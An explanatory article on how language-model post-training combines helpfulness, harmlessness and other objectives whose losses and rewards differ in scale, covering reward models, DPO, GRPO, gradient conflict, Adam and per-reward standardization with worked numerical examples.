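# Balancing helpfulness, harmlessness and other training objectives whose losses differ in scale

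## Helpfulness, harmlessness and the places where training combines them

Developers build a language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In post-training, developers shape how it answers people. They usually want answers that serve the user and do no damage, and often honesty or correct mathematics as well. Each of these objectives enters training as a number to push up or down. The numbers come from different sources and differ in size, but they all act on the same parameters, the adjustable values that determine what the model writes. Developers therefore have to combine them, and the model's behavior depends partly on how they do it.

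Researchers have studied helpfulness and harmlessness more than any other pair of objectives. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected separate human judgements for each. Paid workers chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn. For the helpfulness set, they asked for ordinary assistance and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful response. The first round gave 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers deliberately let the workers decide what both words meant, so in this line of work "harmless" in effect describes the response that such raters would not pick as more harmful.

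Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness "often stand in opposition to each other". When they trained a scoring model mainly on data for one aim and tested it on data for the other, it did much worse than chance. This means that the answer one kind of rater prefers tends to be the one the other kind rejects. If the aims were unrelated, the model would have scored at about chance.

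*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scored model responses with two automatic graders, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In one example, a user asked for a US senator's home address. A response that supplied a purported address scored 9.63 for helpfulness and −30.25 for harmlessness, while a response that declined scored −0.46 and 15.13. Answering therefore raised the helpfulness score by 10.09 points and lowered the harmlessness score by 45.38.

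Some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness seems to come more from the grader than from the request. In a second case from Vu and colleagues, a user wanted help with a phishing website. One response refused and offered advice on collecting data lawfully, while the other only refused. The first scored 16.87 points higher for helpfulness and 6.19 points lower for harmlessness, although neither helped with the phishing.

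In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained graders on Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, or both. They tested them on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes innocent questions with alarming words in them. The graders trained on both did worse than the helpfulness-only graders on prompts that should be answered, and worse than the harmlessness-only graders on prompts that should be refused. When the prompt should be answered, the helpfulness-only graders rated the answer higher in 91.36% of cases, the mixed graders in 63.91% and the harmlessness-only graders in 5.76%. When it should be refused, the harmlessness-only graders rated the refusal higher in 98.67% of cases, the mixed graders in 86.08% and the helpfulness-only graders in 11.51%. The largest grader had only 1.7 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues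 had found that larger models handle both aims together better, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current systems.

### Loss, gradient and update

Training needs a number that says how badly the model is doing. This is the loss, written $L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew. An update moves the parameters a small step the other way:

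$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a reward, which training should raise, the sign flips. The length of the gradient, its magnitude, sets how hard an objective pushes on the model. The value of the loss does not: adding 100 to a loss leaves its gradient exactly as it was.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest use of these methods in post-training. The developer gathers examples of good responses. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in an example. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

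The recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard starts with SFT, then trains a reward model on human judgements, and then applies reinforcement learning against that reward model (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The last two steps give the approach its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Today's pipelines have more stages, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) groups into SFT, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

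### Reward models

A reward model is the automatic grader of the examples above: a network, usually built from a language model, that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number $r(x,y)$. People find it easier to compare two responses than to grade one, so the training data consist of pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

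$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores predict an even split among raters, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% choose the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. With $y_w$ for the response the rater chose and $y_l$ for the other, the loss for a pair is

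$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. This gap measures how predictably raters would choose one response over the other, not how much the choice matters. For the senator's address, the gaps of 10 for help and 45 for harm both mean that the raters' choice is nearly certain, so they don't imply that the harm matters four and a half times as much as the help.

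### Reinforcement learning with PPO and GRPO

In the reinforcement learning stage the model writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

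Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, called the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, normally the model after SFT. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and that without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

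The weight given to the penalty varies in practice. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without the penalty, and some current work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits it. The penalty is itself another weighted objective, so doubling the scale of the reward without changing $\beta$ halves its weight relative to the reward.

Raw rewards are a noisy training signal because some prompts earn high scores whatever the model writes. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is the difference between a response's score and a baseline. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage's size. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which is trained to predict future reward. PPO also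 limits each step by comparing a token's new probability with its old one. Once the ratio of new to old leaves a narrow band around 1, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective.

The value model is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to do without it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt (64 in that work) and uses the group as its own baseline:

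$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 1, 5 and 5. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so the advantages, which are the standardized rewards, are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Rewards of 10, 10, 50 and 50 give the same advantages, so the scale of a single reward doesn't matter. When there are several rewards, the effect of their scales depends on whether they are standardized before or after they are added.

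### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the objective above has a known best solution: the ideal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, this expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, so that awkward extra term cancels. Write $\rho(y)$ for the probability that the policy gives to response $y$, divided by the probability that the reference gives to it. What remains is then the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

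$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the dataset. Its gradient raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the other, and it does so more strongly the more wrongly the model currently ranks the two. That weighting matters: a simpler version without it could make the model degenerate in the authors' experiments.

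When a model is trained on several objectives, each objective has its own labels and therefore its own DPO loss. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from this setup. Vu and colleagues point out that when two objectives label the same pair of responses, their gradients lie along one line and differ only by a multiplying factor. If helpfulness favours the first response and harmlessness the second, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

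### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

The plainest way to turn two objectives into one number is a weighted sum, the commonest form of what researchers call scalarization:

$$r = w\, r_{\text{helpful}} + (1-w)\, r_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1.$$

Researchers can vary $w$ to produce a range of models that balance the objectives differently, as *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) does with an objective of this shape. On the scores that Vu and colleagues report, supplying the senator's address ranks above declining only when $w$ exceeds 0.82. In the phishing case, refusing with lawful advice ranks above a bare refusal when $w$ exceeds 0.27.

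Comparing the resulting models calls for a standard that does not itself depend on a weight. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no possible model dominates it, so that any gain on one objective must cost something on another, and the Pareto front is the set of all such models. (Dominance between models in this sense has nothing to do with one objective dominating an update, a separate use of the word.)

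*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of training the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with separate helpfulness and safety labels. The table gives some of the results. Safe RLHF treats harmlessness as a constraint, while GAPO, the paper's own method, combines gradients. The setting $p$ controls how GAPO rescales them.

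| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Models in the table that score higher on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, after SFT | 2.33 | 1.78 | Safe RLHF, GAPO with either setting |
| PPO on helpfulness alone | 9.52 | −11.77 | none |
| PPO on harmlessness alone | −7.21 | 13.05 | none |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | GAPO with either setting |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | none |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | none |

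Four of the six models are on the Pareto front, meaning that no other model in the table improves one of their scores without lowering the other. Being on the front is a weak recommendation, because it does not settle how to balance the two scores, and two of the four are models that hardly anyone would want to release. The table also does not establish that any of the four is Pareto optimal in the strict sense, since an untested method might beat it on both scores.

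### Five places to combine objectives

Between the raw data and the change in the parameters, a developer can bring the objectives together at five points.

- Data mixture: the developer mixes examples or prompts for the different objectives in chosen proportions and trains on the result as one dataset.
- Reward: the developer merges the separate scores of a response into one score, from which the algorithm then computes an advantage.
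- Advantage: the algorithm computes an advantage from each reward separately and merges the advantages.
- Loss: each objective keeps its own loss, and the developer merges the losses into one before taking a gradient.
- Gradient: the algorithm computes one gradient per objective and merges these vectors into a single update, often after changing their lengths or directions.

Developers can also train separate models and merge their parameters afterwards. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) lists merging as one family of remedies, alongside data selection and balancing during training.

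In simple cases, some of these points are equivalent. The gradient of a weighted sum of losses is the same weighted sum of their gradients, so working on gradients makes a difference only if the method alters them. In other cases, the choice of point can change the outcome. In the example of the senator's address, with equal weights, adding the rewards puts declining ahead by 17.6 points, and training pushes firmly towards refusal. If the developer instead gives each objective its own DPO loss on this one pair and adds the losses, each loss depends only on which response won, not by how much. The two losses then balance when the odds between answering and declining are the same as in the reference model. Researchers therefore cannot expect a weight that works at one of these points to give the same balance at another.

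## Why adding the objectives lets one of them dominate

Equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness do not guarantee equal influence. In a weighted sum, each objective's influence on the model is its weight times the size of its training signal, which depends on the labels, the grader and the current state of the model. That size can differ several-fold between objectives without anyone choosing it. Researchers usually call this a difference of scale, but "scale" can refer to four separate quantities.

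### Four meanings of scale

Every loss has a level (its value) and a gradient magnitude (the length of its gradient). Objectives expressed as rewards also have a spread, which is how much the scores vary among the model's responses to the same prompt. Speed of learning is how much the objective improves per training step. The table shows how adding a constant to an objective or multiplying it by ten affects each quantity.

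| Quantity | After adding 100 | After multiplying by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss level | 100 higher | 10 times as large |
| Gradient magnitude | unchanged | 10 times as large |
| Spread of the reward | unchanged | 10 times as large |
| Speed of learning | unchanged | faster, unstable or unchanged, depending on the optimizer and the learning rate |

DPO gives a clean case of equal levels with unequal gradients. At the start of training the policy and the reference are the same model, so $\rho(y) = 1$ for every response and the loss for every pair is $-\log \sigma(0) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$. This holds for any objective, any dataset and any $\beta$. The gradient for one pair, from the formula that Rafailov and colleagues derive, is at that moment

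$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

An objective trained with $\beta = 0.5$ therefore has a gradient five times as large as the same objective with $\beta = 0.1$, even though the loss is identical. The gradient also depends on how much raters agree. If they split 90 to 10 over a pair, the opposing labels partly cancel and leave 0.8 of the gradient that unanimous labels would give. A 60 to 40 split leaves 0.2. Datasets with these two splits both start with a loss of 0.693, but their gradients differ by a factor of four.

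*MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) presents a problem with two parameters and two losses that start at nearly the same value, 2.08 and 2.16. The gradient lengths at that starting point, calculated from the paper's formulas, are 2.9 and 23.4. Both losses have the same optimum, so no trade-off is necessary. Training on the plain average still reduced the steeper loss first and took 1,201 steps to reach the shared optimum, compared with 265 for the paper's method of weighting the gradients.

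Loss level matters when a training method uses it to set the weights. In *Bounded Precision-Geometry Scaling for Robust Multi-Task Learning under Loss Scale Mismatch*, Subedi (2026) multiplied the losses of a synthetic problem by factors of up to 1,000 without changing the tasks. The overall score fell from 0.780 to 0.637 under a well-known scheme that learns a weight for each loss.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that shifting all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount leaves the best policy unchanged, so learning depends on how much the rewards differ between responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when the scores vary little among a model's responses, the training objective is nearly flat and policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, make slow progress, even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. The spread also depends on the model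 being trained, because the same reward model can give varied scores to one language model's responses and almost uniform scores to another's. If a safe response earns a reward of 1 and an unsafe one earns 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a model that is safe half the time and about 0.1 for one that is safe 99% of the time. In a plain sum of rewards, harmlessness then provides about a fifth of the signal it did before, even though its weight hasn't changed.

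A large gradient might be acceptable if it meant that the objective had a lot to gain. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, using three language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained with GRPO on a mixture of coding, number puzzles, mathematics and financial questions, and separately on three sets of mathematics problems. They sampled the tasks equally often and used the same reward rule for each: 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

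In the mathematics mixture, basic arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times as large as the other tasks, so its gradients were up to 5.7 times as long, yet it improved least in the second half of training. In the broader mixture, coding had the largest gradients and some of the smallest gains. To test whether gradient size was a useful guide, Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with larger gradients more often. Average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, by up to 3.7 percentage points.

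The squared length of a noisy gradient overstates the true value, so Wu and colleagues estimated it by multiplying gradients from two halves of each batch, whose noise is independent. To save computation, they did this only for the network's last attention block. They also checked whether the rewards, the advantages, or the lengths of prompts and responses explained the differences between tasks. None did, so a shared reward scale does not ensure comparable gradients.

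### Two gradients, worked in full

Whether a large gradient harms another objective depends on direction as well as size. Suppose a model has two parameters, and that at some point in training the gradients of the two losses are

$$g_{\text{help}} = (10,\ 0), \qquad g_{\text{harm}} = (-0.5,\ 0.866),$$

where $g_{\text{harm}}$ belongs to the harmlessness loss. The lengths are 10 and 1. The inner product is $10 \times (-0.5) = -5$, so the cosine of the angle between them is $-5/(10 \times 1) = -0.5$ and the angle is 120 degrees. That is a gradient conflict.

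A small step $-\eta G$ changes each loss by about $-\eta\, g \cdot G$, where $g$ is that loss's gradient. With the plain sum, $G = (9.5,\ 0.866)$, and the helpfulness loss falls by about $95\eta$. For harmlessness, $g_{\text{harm}} \cdot G = -4.75 + 0.75 = -4$, so its loss rises by about $4\eta$. The update makes the model less harmless even though the sum weights both losses equally.

If both gradients are scaled to length 1 before adding, the sum becomes $(1,\ 0) + (-0.5,\ 0.866) = (0.5,\ 0.866)$. Its inner product with $g_{\text{harm}}$ is $-0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5$, so the harmlessness loss now falls by $0.5\eta$, and the helpfulness loss falls by $5\eta$. A direction that improves both objectives therefore exists, but the plain sum does not produce it. Chen and colleagues also illustrate this failure for weighted sums in preference training.

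The general condition takes one line. Write $\theta$ here for the angle between the gradients. The smaller objective improves when its inner product with the sum is positive:

$$g_{\text{harm}} \cdot (g_{\text{help}} + g_{\text{harm}}) = \|g_{\text{help}}\|\,\|g_{\text{harm}}\| \cos\theta + \|g_{\text{harm}}\|^2 > 0.$$

If the angle is 90 degrees or less, this always holds. If it is more, the cosine is negative, and dividing by $\|g_{\text{harm}}\|^2$ gives

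$$\frac{\|g_{\text{help}}\|}{\|g_{\text{harm}}\|} < \frac{1}{|\cos\theta|}.$$

At 120 degrees the limit is 2, and the example has a ratio of 10. The limit tightens quickly as the conflict sharpens:

| Angle between the gradients | Largest ratio of lengths at which the smaller objective still improves |
|---|---|
| 90 degrees or less | no limit |
| 100 degrees | 5.8 |
| 120 degrees | 2.0 |
| 150 degrees | 1.15 |
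| 180 degrees | none above 1 |

Each weight multiplies the length of its objective's gradient. In the example, both objectives improve if the weight on harmlessness is between 5 and 20 times the weight on helpfulness. Below that range harmlessness gets worse, and above it helpfulness gets worse. If the angle between the gradients is 180 degrees, no weights can improve both, because anything that improves one objective worsens the other.

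The same arithmetic shows that imbalance and conflict are different problems. If the harmlessness gradient had been $(0.5,\ 0.866)$, 60 degrees from the helpfulness gradient, the plain sum would have lowered the harmlessness loss by $6\eta$, mostly because of the helpfulness gradient. If the two gradients had equal length and were 120 degrees apart, both objectives would improve despite the conflict. The plain sum makes an objective worse only when the other gradient is both larger and in conflict with it. Imbalance alone can still slow an objective down, because a learning rate low enough to keep the large objective stable may be far too low for the small one.

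In practice, differences in gradient size may be more specific to combining objectives than conflicts in direction are. In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) trained image models on several tasks at once. They compared the gradients of two tasks on the same image, and the gradients of two images for the same task. Gradients pointed against each other about as much between images as between tasks, but their lengths differed more between tasks in every setting. The researchers call the comparison a coarse indicator, and it covers only image models, but it suggests that some disagreement in direction is normal even when a model is learning a single task.

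### The same condition for rewards

In reinforcement learning, the spread of the rewards takes the place of gradient length. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, consider an idealized update that multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta s}$, where $s$ is the combined score, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. They prove that the expected reward for an objective changes by approximately

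$$\eta\, \text{Cov}(r_{\text{harm}},\, s),$$

taken over the model's own responses to a prompt and averaged over prompts. Covariance is positive when responses that score high on one measure tend to score high on the other. An objective therefore improves if the responses with the best combined scores also tend to be good by its own standard.

For one prompt and a weighted sum $s = w_1 r_{\text{help}} + w_2 r_{\text{harm}}$, let $\sigma_{\text{help}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{harm}}$ stand for the standard deviations of the two rewards and $c$ for their correlation. The covariance is then $w_2 \sigma_{\text{harm}}^2 + w_1 c\, \sigma_{\text{help}} \sigma_{\text{harm}}$. If $c$ is negative, harmlessness improves only when

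$$\frac{w_1 \sigma_{\text{help}}}{w_2 \sigma_{\text{harm}}} < \frac{1}{|c|}.$$

This is the same condition as for gradients, with the correlation in place of the cosine. At a correlation of −0.5, helpfulness scores can vary up to twice as much as harmlessness scores before harmlessness starts to fall. If the only choice is between supplying the senator's address and declining, the correlation is −1, and the reward with the larger weighted gap between the two responses determines which one is favored.

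Lu and Jiang's experiments partly support the law. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on instructions with checkable constraints, rewarding constraint following, helpfulness and conciseness. Under a fixed weighted sum, helpfulness had the smallest average covariance with the combined score, and the covariance was negative for 42% of prompts. Helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value, while constraint following rose by 0.19. The law was less informative on mathematics problems, where accuracy dropped from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36 although almost no prompts had a negative covariance. The law describes a single update, and small effects can add up over hundreds of updates to a result it does not predict.

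### What Adam cancels and what it leaves

So far the updates have been plain gradient descent. Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed to give each parameter its own step size. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares. Leaving out two small corrections, it changes the parameter by

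$$-\eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

Multiply the whole loss by a factor $k$. Every gradient grows by $k$, so $m$ becomes $km$ and $v$ becomes $k^2 v$, and the step is

$$-\eta\, \frac{km}{\sqrt{k^2 v}} = -\eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

The factor cancels, as Kingma and Ba point out. It might seem to follow that scale is no longer a concern.

When the loss is a sum, Adam no longer cancels a constant that multiplies only one of the terms. Suppose the loss is $kL_1 + L_2$, where $L_1$ and $L_2$ have gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ for some parameter. Adam receives only the total gradient, $k g_1 + g_2$. The running average of this gradient is $k m_1 + m_2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the running averages of $g_1$ and $g_2$, and $v$ is the running average of $(k g_1 + g_2)^2$. Because $k$ multiplies only part of each expression, it doesn't cancel when Adam divides the first by $\sqrt{v}$. As $k$ grows,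 the step approaches $-\eta\, m_1/\sqrt{v_1}$, where $v_1$ is the running average of $g_1^2$. This is the step Adam would take if it trained on $L_1$ alone.

Elich and colleagues derive the same result for networks in which each task has its own output layers on top of a shared body. The scale of a task's loss cancels in that task's output layers, because no other loss affects them, but it does not cancel in the shared body. A language model trained to be helpful and harmless has no separate output layers for the two aims, so the scales of their losses do not cancel anywhere in the model.

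Adam can also slow progress on the smaller objective even when the larger one does not oppose it on average. Suppose that for some parameter the large objective's gradient swings between 10 and −10 from batch to batch, while the small objective's gradient is a steady 1. The swings average out in $m$, leaving about 1, but their squares do not, so $\sqrt{v}$ is about 10. The parameter therefore moves at about a tenth of the speed it would with the small objective alone.

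In *AdaTask*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2022) observed this effect on a synthetic problem with two tasks, one of which had coefficients about ten times as large. They trained with RMSProp, a forerunner of Adam that also divides by $\sqrt{v}$. The step size for the shared parameters stayed close to what the large task would have had alone. They also computed each task's share of the squared updates to every shared parameter, and counted a task as dominating a parameter if its share exceeded 80%. Because the updates are squared, a task passes that threshold when its gradients are just over twice as large as the other's. With equal weights, the large task dominated almost all the shared parameters. To test this measure, they added noise to the 1% of parameters that the large task dominated most. The large task's error rose by up to 175%, and the other task's by 3%.

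Adam's effect on the worked example depends on how the objectives share the parameters. If the gradients stay constant, Adam moves every parameter by the same amount, and the sign of each gradient component determines only the direction. For the sum $(9.5,\ 0.866)$ the step is $-\eta(1,\ 1)$, and the harmlessness loss falls by $0.37\eta$. Adam helps harmlessness here because the second parameter affects harmlessness alone.

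Rotating both gradients by 45 degrees gives $(7.07,\ 7.07)$ and $(-0.97,\ 0.26)$. Their lengths and the angle between them stay the same, and the step is again $-\eta(1,\ 1)$, but the harmlessness loss now rises by $0.71\eta$. Both objectives now depend on both parameters, as they generally do in a language model.

### Gradient clipping

Developers usually clip gradients as well. If the gradient is longer than a set limit, the algorithm shrinks the whole vector to that limit, which prevents a sudden, damaging step. Wu and colleagues used a limit of 1.0. (PPO's restriction on changes in token probabilities is a separate device.)

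Clipping the summed gradient shortens it without changing its direction, so it cannot stop one objective from dominating. In the 120-degree example, the summed gradient has a length of 9.54. Clipping it to length 1 reduces the rise in the harmlessness loss from $4\eta$ to $0.42\eta$, but it reduces the gain in helpfulness by the same factor.

Clipping the summed gradient can slow a small objective that was making good progress. Suppose the gradients are $(10,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1)$, which do not conflict, and the clipping limit is 1. Clipping would leave the smaller gradient unchanged on its own, but clipping the sum multiplies both by about 0.1, so the small objective makes about a tenth of the progress. If this happens at every step, Adam cancels the common factor afterwards. If the large gradient appears only in some batches, the small objective loses most of its influence on the update in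 those batches. Clipping each gradient before adding them avoids the problem, and in the 120-degree example it gives the same sum as scaling both to length 1, but it requires computing a separate gradient for every objective.

### Where the differences come from

Some differences in scale come from the units. A program that checks a mathematical answer typically returns 0 or 1, whereas the two graders that scored the senator's address gave values between −30 and 15. If such scores are added without rescaling, the grader with the wider range dominates the total. Other differences come from the form of the loss. For instance, a loss summed over tokens grows with the length of the response.

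A less obvious source is noise in the labels. The Bradley-Terry model says that if a share $p$ of judges prefers one response to another, the difference between their rewards is

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The reward gap between two responses is $\ln 9 = 2.20$ if 90% of judges pick the same one, but only $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$ if 60% do. A reward model that predicts the judges accurately will therefore give smaller gaps for an objective on which they often disagree. Suppose a developer values two objectives equally, but one has clear labels and a typical gap of 2.20, while the other has noisy labels and a typical gap of 0.41. The clear objective then has 5.4 times the influence in an equally weighted sum. At a correlation of −0.5, this ratio is well above the limit of 2, so training would make the noisy objective worse.

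Judges can disagree for good reasons. For example, they may find it harder to say which of two answers is more honest than which is more complete. If all judges instead agree on a pair, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The size of the rewards then depends partly on how long the developer trained the reward model.

The number of objectives on one side also matters. Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe a case in which four objectives, including helpfulness, instruction following and coherence, have similar gradients and harmlessness opposes them. If the four gradients coincide and all five have length 1, the four act as one gradient of length 4. When that combined gradient is at 120 degrees to the harmlessness gradient, any length above 2 makes harmlessness worse, so harmlessness gets worse here even though all five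 gradients are equally long. Scaling every gradient to the same length therefore does not solve the problem. A developer who splits helpfulness into several separately scored qualities has raised its weight, perhaps without noticing.

### Curvature

Wu and colleagues found that large gradients do not mean large gains. One possible explanation is curvature, the rate at which a gradient changes as the parameters move. A bowl-shaped loss $\frac{1}{2} h z^2$, with curvature $h$ and distance $z from the bottom, has gradient $hz$, so its squared gradient is $2h$ times the loss left to remove. If two tasks have the same amount of loss left to remove and one has 33 times the curvature, its squared gradient is 33 times as large. Wu and colleagues prove a looser version of this relation for a wider class of losses. They did not measure the curvature of their tasks, and they say the cause of the imbalance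 remains unknown.

High curvature also makes the worked example's arithmetic too optimistic, because it treats the gradient as constant during a step. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) named the combination of conflicting gradients, a large difference in their sizes, and high curvature the "tragic triad". It hypothesizes that the update then helps the dominant task less, and harms the other task more, than a constant gradient would imply.

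Suppose we minimize the plain sum from the example with a learning rate of 0.01, and the helpfulness loss has a curvature of 200 along its own gradient. Without curvature, one step would lower the helpfulness loss by 0.95. Curvature adds back $\frac{1}{2} \times 200 \times 0.095^2 = 0.90$, so the loss falls by only 0.05. Even without any curvature of its own, the harmlessness loss rises by 0.04 in the same step, nearly as much as the helpfulness loss falls.

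*When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) reports all three conditions in one image model. The experiment added an image reconstruction loss to a contrastive loss, which trains a model to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. The gradients conflicted, their lengths differed widely, and the measured curvature reached the order of a million. The curvature value is hard to interpret on its own, because multiplying both losses by ten would raise it without making the problem harder.

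## Putting rewards on one scale before adding them

If the reward with the widest spread dominates a sum, developers can give every reward the same spread before adding them. GRPO divides by a standard deviation, but developers usually add the rewards first, so GRPO standardizes only the total, after the widest reward has already determined the order of the responses.

### What GRPO does with a summed reward

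Suppose a model writes four responses to one prompt. A reward model scores their helpfulness from 0 to 10, and a safety checker gives 1 to a harmless response and 0 to a harmful one.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total | Advantage if added first | Advantage if standardized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1.15 | 0.26 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0.82 | 1.63 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | −0.82 | −1.63 |
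| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1.15 | −0.26 |

GRPO adds the two scores, subtracts the mean total of 5.5 and divides by the standard deviation of the totals, 3.04. Response A gets the largest advantage even though it is harmful. Response B is nearly as helpful and also harmless, but it gets less reinforcement. Dividing all four totals by the same number cannot change their order or relative distances, so helpfulness still determines the advantages almost entirely, because its standard deviation is 3.16 and that of harmlessness is only 0.5.

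Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, turn this into a theorem. Write $\sigma_i$ for the standard deviation of reward $r_i$ and $\sigma$ for that of the total. In a large group, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma\, \sigma_i}.$$

The formula follows because the advantage is the total reward shifted and divided by constants, which doesn't change its correlation with any individual reward. The formula therefore gives the correlation between a reward and a sum that contains it.

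If the rewards are uncorrelated, the covariances are zero and the formula reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. For example, if two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 25} = 5.10$, so their correlations with the advantage are $1/5.10 = 0.20$ and $5/5.10 = 0.98$. Squaring these correlations gives each reward's share of the variance in the advantage, which is 4% for the first and 96% for the second. When Ichihara and colleagues simulated two rewards with these standard deviations, the advantage followed the second and barely changed with the first.

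The two rewards in the table also have a slightly negative covariance, −0.5, so the correlation between harmlessness and the advantage is negative, at −0.16. The covariance law that Lu and Jiang proved implies that an update on this group would make the model less harmless.

### Standardizing each reward separately

The remedy in MO-GRPO is to reverse the order of the two operations. For $K$ rewards, the advantage of response $g$ becomes

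$$A_g = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{r_{i,g} - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)},$$

with each mean and standard deviation taken over the group. The last column of the table shows the result. Response B now leads clearly, C comes last because it fails on both counts, and A and D, which each satisfy one objective, land near zero.

Ichihara and colleagues prove that when the rewards are uncorrelated, each now has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage. For the rewards with deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations change from 0.20 and 0.98 to 0.71 for both. When two rewards have correlation $\rho$, the paper's general formula simplifies to $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ for each. This is never negative, so the idealized update never lowers one reward to raise the other. In the table, $\rho$ is −0.32 and both correlations with the advantage are 0.58. At $\rho = -1$, the standardized rewards cancel and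 the group provides no training signal.

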